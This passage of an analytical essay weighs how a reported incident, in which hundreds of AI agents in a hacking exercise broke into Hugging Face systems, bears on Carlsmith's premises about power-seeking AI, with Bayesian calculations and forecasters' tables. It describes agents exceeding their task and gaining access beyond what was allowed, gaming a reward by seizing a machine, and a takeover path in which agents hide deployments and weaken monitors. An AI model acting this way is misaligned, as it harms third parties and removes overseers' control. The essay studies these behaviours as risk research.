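Many of the volunteers thought they were unlikely to pass, so they had little to lose. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help agents with different tasks, and METR noticed no attempts to free-ride on others' work. The agents seem to have cared somewhat about the group as well as their scores, possibly because OpenAI trains its models to cooperate when they have an official tool for it.

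The agents may also have been acting partly from habits learned in training. METR found that they often pursued the attack without a clear plan for how it would help, looking for something interesting. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine it was using, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model behind the attack.

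If the agents sought access out of habit, the attack is partly an example of the learned power-seeking Taylor describes, which fits Carlsmith's premises but not Hadshar's.

Critics' explanations for laboratory results fit this case less well. The agents weren't following instructions, since nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face and many recognised that it was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They were confused about how OpenAI would score them, but not about whether they had permission.

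Role-play is harder to rule out, because a model taking a hacking test may be more inclined to hack. But similar behaviour had already appeared in other work. In May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet tried to get around a block on internet access because it couldn't open the documents it needed.

A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to take part, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked system. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

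METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether the AI would have resisted being turned off if shutdown would have kept it from getting a good score. The answer would be more informative about the premise than further details of the break-in.

### From a test to ordinary use

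The share of agents that took part in the attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. If there were 20,000 in total, 3.5% took part, compared with more than 90% of those already active on the message board. The higher figure is the better guide to what similar agents would do if they had already found each other and started cheating. The lower one is closer to the chance that an agent starting a hacking exercise would end up in an attack, but it is a poor guide to what an agent booking flights would do.

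To estimate a rate in ordinary use, we need to know how often the dangerous situation arises:

rate in use = P(situation) × P(behaviour | situation)

Suppose a model attempts blackmail in 80% of cases where someone threatens to replace it and it has compromising information about that person. If that situation arises in one job out of a million, we should expect less than one attempt per million jobs. A behaviour that occurs in only 3.5% of cases would happen 350 times per million jobs if the situation that provoked it came up in one job out of a hundred.

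Safeguards can change the second factor. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This supports Carlsmith's point that the same system can be safe in some circumstances and unsafe in others. But if the original rate were 20%, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 2,000 break-ins per million exercises.

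A perfect record has limits too. Suppose a model completes 10,000 independent trials without once seeking power. The highest failure rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with this record is the one that would produce no failures 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

This gives a *p* of about 0.03%, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that, or about 300 cases in a million uses. The true rate might be zero, but the trials can't show that. To lower the limit to one case in a million uses, researchers would need about three million trials without a failure.

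The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble ordinary use. If researchers instead ran 10 scenarios 1,000 times each, and the model always did the same thing in a given scenario, they would have only 10 independent results, and the upper limit would be 26%. Testing a wider variety of scenarios can therefore tell researchers more than repeating the same few many times.

### From small acts to catastrophic ones

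The agents had very little to lose by cheating. Carlsmith compares an AI's best rogue option with its best acceptable one, and an agent given an impossible exercise gets almost nothing from behaving well. Even a small chance that the attack would help could then make it more attractive than doing nothing, unless the agent objected strongly to hacking. This fits OpenAI's finding that the cheating occurred mainly on exercises no model could solve.

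An AI system that was doing well at its assigned work would give up much more by trying to take over the world. The attack shows that these agents' objections to hacking were weak, but it doesn't show how strongly they would object to disempowering humanity, or whether they would gain anything from it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a more worrying conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects agents to become able to hide a rogue deployment inside an AI company. Those agents could then weaken the systems meant to catch them and recruit each new generation of models, until they controlled the company's AI development.

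Cotra is comparing how serious the incidents are, not estimating a probability, and the remaining distance could be much harder to cover. But she points out something a simple count of incidents would miss, which is that the agents went to great lengths to fool an automated scorer but made little effort to deceive people. Cotra thinks they could easily have deceived people if they had wanted to. If she is right, their goals were the main limit on the damage, and different training could change those goals.

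The LessWrong post suggests another reason to take the attack seriously. OpenAI had presumably never rewarded its models for breaking into another company, yet the agents did it, which suggests that an AI may adopt a drastic new strategy when that would help it reach its goal. This would answer a common doubt about whether AIs would attempt a takeover, which is that models will stick to the kinds of behaviour they learned in training. But as the post also notes, the agents were already taking a hacking test, and hacking a second target is a smaller change than going from office work to seizing power.

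### From today's models to abler ones

More capable models could be more dangerous even if their goals stayed the same. According to the LessWrong post, a score-seeking AI would eventually find that the most reliable way to secure a high score was to disempower the people who could lower it. This assumes that takeover would be easy enough to be worth the risk, and that the AI would aim to protect its score over a long period. The agents in July seem to have focused mostly on the exercise in front of them.

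Their goals could also change. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy of a model might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, and pass that goal to other copies through shared memory. The July agents spread techniques and working habits to each other very quickly, but nobody has shown that they spread a new long-term goal, which would matter much more.

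Trends in existing models are worrying but hard to extrapolate. In a 2022 study that Hadshar cites, Pan and colleagues found that when the reward was faulty, more capable agents departed further from what their designers intended, sometimes very suddenly. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. But developers respond to what they find and may train the next model differently, and we can't tell from past results whether their corrections will work.

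Corrections could make the evidence less reliable if models learn to avoid only the cheating that developers notice. To check for this, researchers would need to test models on kinds of cheating that their training did not cover.

### How far a result should move the premise

A result is evidence for the premise if it is more likely when the premise is true than when it is false. Take Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy. If a result is twice as likely when the premise is true, the new probability is

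(0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57

or 57%. A result half as likely when the premise is true would instead lower it to 25%.

A factor of two is a defensible guess for the Hugging Face attack. Someone who thought safe systems would be fairly easy to build might have expected an experimental model to cheat on impossible tasks with its usual safeguards turned off, but they probably would not have expected hundreds of agents to attack another company. The main model was a prototype, though, so the attack is limited evidence about systems that look attractive to deploy.

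The same event should raise confidence in Hadshar's version of the premise much more, since one clear case is enough to support it. It hardly affects MIRI's claim about superintelligences, because these agents were much less capable.

METR and OpenAI published separate reports about the attack, and many commentators have drawn on both, but all of these accounts should be counted as evidence from one event. Someone who treated the two reports as independent results, each twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false, would wrongly raise the premise's probability from 40% to 73%. Incidents at other companies provide more evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat.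 These incidents are not fully independent, because the companies use similar training methods.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose researchers give a new model an apparent opportunity to seize a valuable computer system, and it declines. If premise 3 is false, assume that the model was certain to decline. If the premise is true, the result depends on whether the model recognised the test:

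- If it can't recognise tests and would decline only 10% of the time, the probability of the premise falls from 40% to about 6%.
- If it usually recognises tests and would decline 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 37.5%.

Claude Opus 4's behaviour in the blackmail scenario suggests that this is a practical problem. Awareness of a test had a different effect at Hugging Face, where the agents knew that OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability and misbehaved in order to pass. A model that recognises a test can therefore behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use, depending on what it thinks the test rewards.

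### The results that would matter most

The premise would become much more probable if a model took lasting control of resources during ordinary work, with its normal safeguards on and an achievable task. The evidence would be especially strong if the model kept those resources after finishing, because the goal of completing the task couldn't explain that. If such a result were ten times as likely when the premise is true as when it is false, it would raise the premise's probability from 40% to 87%. Finding the same behaviour in models from several developers, or finding that it returned after training meant to remove it, would be further evidence that safe systems are hard to build.

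Resistance to an unambiguous shutdown order would also be important if researchers had ruled out confusion about which instruction took priority. They could do this by ordering the shutdown after the model had finished its task. A model that still resisted would presumably be trying to keep running for some reason other than completing the task.

Results would make the premise substantially less likely only if capable models turned down real advantages when they had no sign that anyone was testing them. Researchers could give agents difficult work over many weeks and leave them ways to gain extra access that would clearly improve their results. If the agents consistently reported these opportunities and accepted failure when a task was impossible, even in situations unlike those in their training, their behaviour would be hard to explain as a narrow habit. The evidence would be stronger if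 each new generation behaved better than the last without becoming better at recognising tests.

Developers could also retrain a model like the one behind the July attack, removing only the tasks that had rewarded it for cheating, and see whether it still broke into other systems when given an impossible exercise. If the behaviour vanished, even in unfamiliar settings, that would suggest that a fixable training error had caused it. If the model still sought extra access whenever access was useful, developers would have much more reason to suspect instrumental convergence.

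## How the overall estimate changes under weaker readings

Anyone who doubts instrumental convergence can express that doubt by assigning lower probabilities to Carlsmith's premises. Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of his 2021 report, most of which give a probability for every premise. The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters.

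The table shows a selection of the figures from *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and from Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
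| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
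| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

### Doubts about motives and doubts about defences

Thorstad and Garfinkel both questioned instrumental convergence in their reviews, and they gave the two lowest figures for premise 3. Every other reviewer who estimated that premise gave it at least 30%. We would expect this pattern if instrumental convergence mainly supports premise 3.

Garfinkel's 15% for premise 3 is 150 times Thorstad's 0.1%. If Carlsmith had used Garfinkel's figure and changed nothing else, his overall estimate would have been 1.9%. With Thorstad's figure, it would have been about 0.01%. Wanting a better argument for the thesis is a reason to lower the probability of premise 3, but 0.1% also requires great confidence that safe systems won't be much harder to build. Someone who started at 0.1% and thought the Hugging Face attack was twice as likely if the premise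 was true as if it was false would still be at only 0.2%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy in 2021, kept Carlsmith's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4, but his overall estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's because he expected APS systems to arrive later and be easier to stop. He pointed out that rivals and institutions already restrain powerful agents with bad aims, including states and large companies. He also expected specialised AI systems to help defend computer networks, and thought governments could stop shipments of chips to a rogue system or destroy its data centres.

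Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems protects people only if people can still compete. He imagined a world of very powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. These systems might limit one another's power while humans lost control to all of them. He thought people could compete if they learned to build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones. But he saw relying on weaker tools, or on misaligned systems that still did useful work, as a temporary fix at best.

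Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith also disagreed about premise 6. Aschenbrenner argued that people would fight hard against a system with terrible goals and probably win, so most successful takeovers would be by systems that were only subtly misaligned. For example, such a system might maximise GDP, properly understood, but neglect opera. Carlsmith thought that in most cases where the first five premises came true, people would have wanted to stop the takeover and failed.

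### The superforecasters

The superforecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with others on a shared platform and made their last forecasts in May 2023.

They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the rest. Their medians for premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. Their medians for premises 4 to 6 multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The largest proportional gap is on premise 5, where replacing Carlsmith's 40% with their 5% would by itself reduce his total to 0.6%.

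The superforecasters gave 58% to the premise that instrumental convergence most directly supports, so they didn't reach a low total by rejecting it. Their doubts were about whether power-seeking systems would do enormous damage, whether that damage would permanently end human control, and whether losing control would be an existential catastrophe. The lower figures for premises 4 and 5 could reflect a weaker reading of the thesis or confidence in human defences, and the medians don't show which.

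Carlsmith said he hadn't moved far towards the superforecasters' estimates because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him, superforecasters have less of a track record on questions this distant, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on premise 6, which he sees as largely a question of ethics. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, reasoning that he would have grown more confident if they had given higher figures.

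*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's views. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, said that their subgroup had barely argued.

In a later exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. A better proof that power is useful would probably matter less to such people than another incident like the one in July.

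### Whether multiplying lowered the answers

Good Judgment added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy. It asked forecasters whether the product of their premise probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

The forecasters' published totals give only a partial answer. For 13 of the 21, the total equals the product of the probabilities they gave the premises, apart from rounding. They may have calculated it that way, in which case the totals don't tell us what they would have guessed directly.

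Four others gave totals above their products, although one of those is an average of two forecasts and isn't strictly comparable. One forecaster's premise probabilities multiply to 0.007%, but the total given is 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, with a total of 15%. Only one gave a total clearly below the product, at 12% instead of 16%. The remaining three gave no single usable figure.

Kokotajlo, one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, also gave an overall estimate higher than the product of his six probabilities. They multiply to 44%, but he estimated 65%, partly because he was worried about the fallacy. Garfinkel had likewise expected a larger number than his premises produced. When people's products and direct estimates differ, the product is usually lower. This fits Soares's complaint, but there are too few forecasters to show which number is closer to the truth, and some may have misunderstood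 a question.

The superforecasters' own figures are a poor test because the median for each premise can come from a different person, so multiplying the medians can give a total that hardly anyone in the group believes. In May 2023, their median premises multiplied to 0.2%, but their median total was 1%. In September 2022, the product was 0.9% and the median total was 0.3%.

### What has happened to premises 1 and 2

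In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that APS systems would become feasible by 2070. He defines these as systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings significant power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would lead to.

As of late 2026, AI systems largely meet that standard. Scientific research is on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks, and AI systems now prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days and collected credentials because they expected them to be useful. Premise 2 is easier to settle, since companies already run millions of agents and compete to build more capable ones.

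If both premises are certain, Carlsmith's other four figures give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or 9.9%, nearly twice his original 5.1%. The same change raises Tarsney's total from 3.5% to 8% and Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 2.6%.

These increases assume that the later figures stay the same, but those figures may need revising. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about alignment partly because he expected APS systems to arrive after people had long experience with other advanced AI. Earlier arrival weakens that reason. However, someone who counts today's agents as APS systems has to judge premise 3 for systems like them rather than for much more single-minded planners, which could lower the estimate.

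### Recalculating with weaker and stronger readings

In the next table, premises 1 and 2 are 100% in every row except the first, and premise 6 is 95% in every row. Only the first row is Carlsmith's own estimate. The figures for the weak and strong readings are illustrations, since no reading of the thesis implies an exact probability.

| Assumptions | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
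| Carlsmith's original figures | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| The same, with premises 1 and 2 met | 40% | 65% | 40% | 9.9% |
| Weak reading | 20% | 35% | 40% | 2.7% |
| Strong reading | 80% | 90% | 80% | 55% |
| Weak reading, easy takeover | 20% | 35% | 90% | 6.0% |
| Strong reading, hard takeover | 80% | 90% | 5% | 3.4% |

On the weak reading, power would help with many goals, but most systems with faulty goals would seek little or none of it. Premise 3 becomes less likely because fewer faults would lead systems to seek power in the situations they actually meet. Premise 4 becomes less likely because the systems that did seek power would usually take too little to cause $1 trillion of damage. Thorstad similarly finds that instrumental convergence supports both the difficulty premise and the power-seeking premise.

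Lowering both figures is justified only if the reader has both doubts. Someone who doubts that faulty systems will seek power, but expects those that do to be as ruthless as Carlsmith imagines, should lower premise 3 and leave premise 4 at 65%. The total is then 4.9%, almost the same as Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, because halving premise 3 roughly cancels the effect of APS systems having arrived.

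Premise 5 stays at 40% in the weak row because it already assumes that AI systems have sought power and done enormous damage, which leaves less reason to think their ambitions are modest. But the damage might come from many small thefts, in which case 40% would be too high. Premise 6 could also be lower, because the future might not be so bad if the systems that took over cared somewhat about people, as a weak reading allows. Lowering it to 50% would bring the weak total down to 1.4%.

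The strong reading raises the probability of all three premises. If most faulty goals lead systems to seek as much power as they can, developers will find it hard to build safe systems, and failures will rarely stay small. Premise 5 becomes more likely because such systems would keep trying until they had control, and would not give it back. The overall estimate is still 55%, well below the probability of more than 90% that MIRI's leaders give for extinction.

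The last two rows show that a weaker reading can give a higher overall estimate. When takeover is easy, a system with only a slight preference for power may succeed once it tries, so the probability of premise 5 can be high even on the weak reading. The total in that case is 6.0%, compared with 3.4% for systems that have a strong preference for power but face the defences implied by the superforecasters' 5%.

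Easy takeover could also raise the probabilities of premises 3 and 4, because a system that expects to succeed risks less by trying. If premise 3 rose to 30% and premise 4 to 60%, the overall estimate under the weak reading with easy takeover would be 15%. The estimate would still be close to zero if the systems objected to ruling people, however easily they could do it.

### Why a median can be far below a mean

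A reader might not know which row to believe. Suppose someone gives the weak reading, at 2.7%, a probability of 75%, and the strong reading, at 55%, a probability of 25%. The most likely figure is 2.7%, and it is also the median. But the chance of catastrophe is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

(0.75 × 0.027) + (0.25 × 0.55) ≈ 0.16

or 16%, about six times the median.

“Dissolving” AI Risk, an essay posted on the EA Forum in 2022, addresses this kind of uncertainty. It treats the probability of each premise as uncertain, draws a possible value for each one, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. It then summarises the results by the geometric mean of their odds. For four results, this means multiplying their odds, taking the fourth root, and converting the answer back into a probability.

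An example with two premises shows how much the choice of summary matters. In the example, each premise is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The product then has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 9% and a 25% chance of being 81%. Its median is 9%, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 13%, and the ordinary mean is 25%.

A critic in the comments argued for averaging each premise's probability first and then multiplying. In the example, each premise averages 50%, so the product is 25%. The critic is right about the probability that both premises are true. Across thousands of such cases, both premises would hold in about a quarter of them, so an estimate of 13% would be too low.

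The chance of catastrophe remains 25% until research shows which of the four possible cases is real. The risk is below 10% in three of them, so that research would probably bring good news. Governments could also use it to judge whether a drastic precaution was justified.

The twelve reviewers' totals are skewed in the same way. If we count “more than 77%” as 77% and “less than 0.001%” as 0.001%, their mean is 17%, their median is just under 3%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.3%. Leaving out Thorstad's very low figure would raise the geometric mean to 3.4% but the ordinary mean only to 18%. The geometric mean is therefore very sensitive to whether a sceptic writes one in a thousand or one in five million, while the ordinary mean depends mostly on the few reviewers with very high totals.

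Averaging each premise first also has a weakness when the premises are related. Nine of the reviewers gave figures for all six. Multiplying their average figures for each premise gives 5.6%, but multiplying each reviewer's own figures and then averaging the products gives 11%. The second figure is higher because people who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the others. Drawing a figure for each premise separately, as the 2022 essay does, loses this correlation by combining one person's view of alignment with another person's view of human defences.

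Neither average has to be right, since the reviewers aren't a random sample and a reader may have good reasons to trust some of them more than others. But looking moderate doesn't make the median a good estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### Recent estimates without a list of premises

Hubinger's September 2026 estimate, a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, covers a narrower event than the similar 9.9% in the recalculation of Carlsmith's estimate, which also counts disempowerment and runs to 2070. Someone who accepted both Hubinger's estimate and Carlsmith's premises would have to give at least some of those premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, unless much of the danger came by other routes, such as people misusing AI.

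Hubinger has published reasons for concern, but they mostly bear on premise 3. Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a scale of difficulty from the AI researcher Chris Olah that includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in mathematics. Hubinger compares training away easily detected faults, such as reward hacking, to building the steam engine, and expects developers to succeed if alignment requires nothing more. But Hubinger thinks alignment could very possibly be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence so far rules this out.

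A reader could agree with all of this and still arrive at almost any total in the recalculation table, because the argument is about how hard alignment is. Reaching 10% also requires a view about how much power misaligned systems would seek and whether people could stop them.

Bentham's Bulldog gets 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stated stages, so a critic such as Harms can change one probability and calculate a new total. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022 without giving new figures for the premises. If Carlsmith or Hubinger came to believe only the usefulness claim, readers could not work out how far either estimate should fall.
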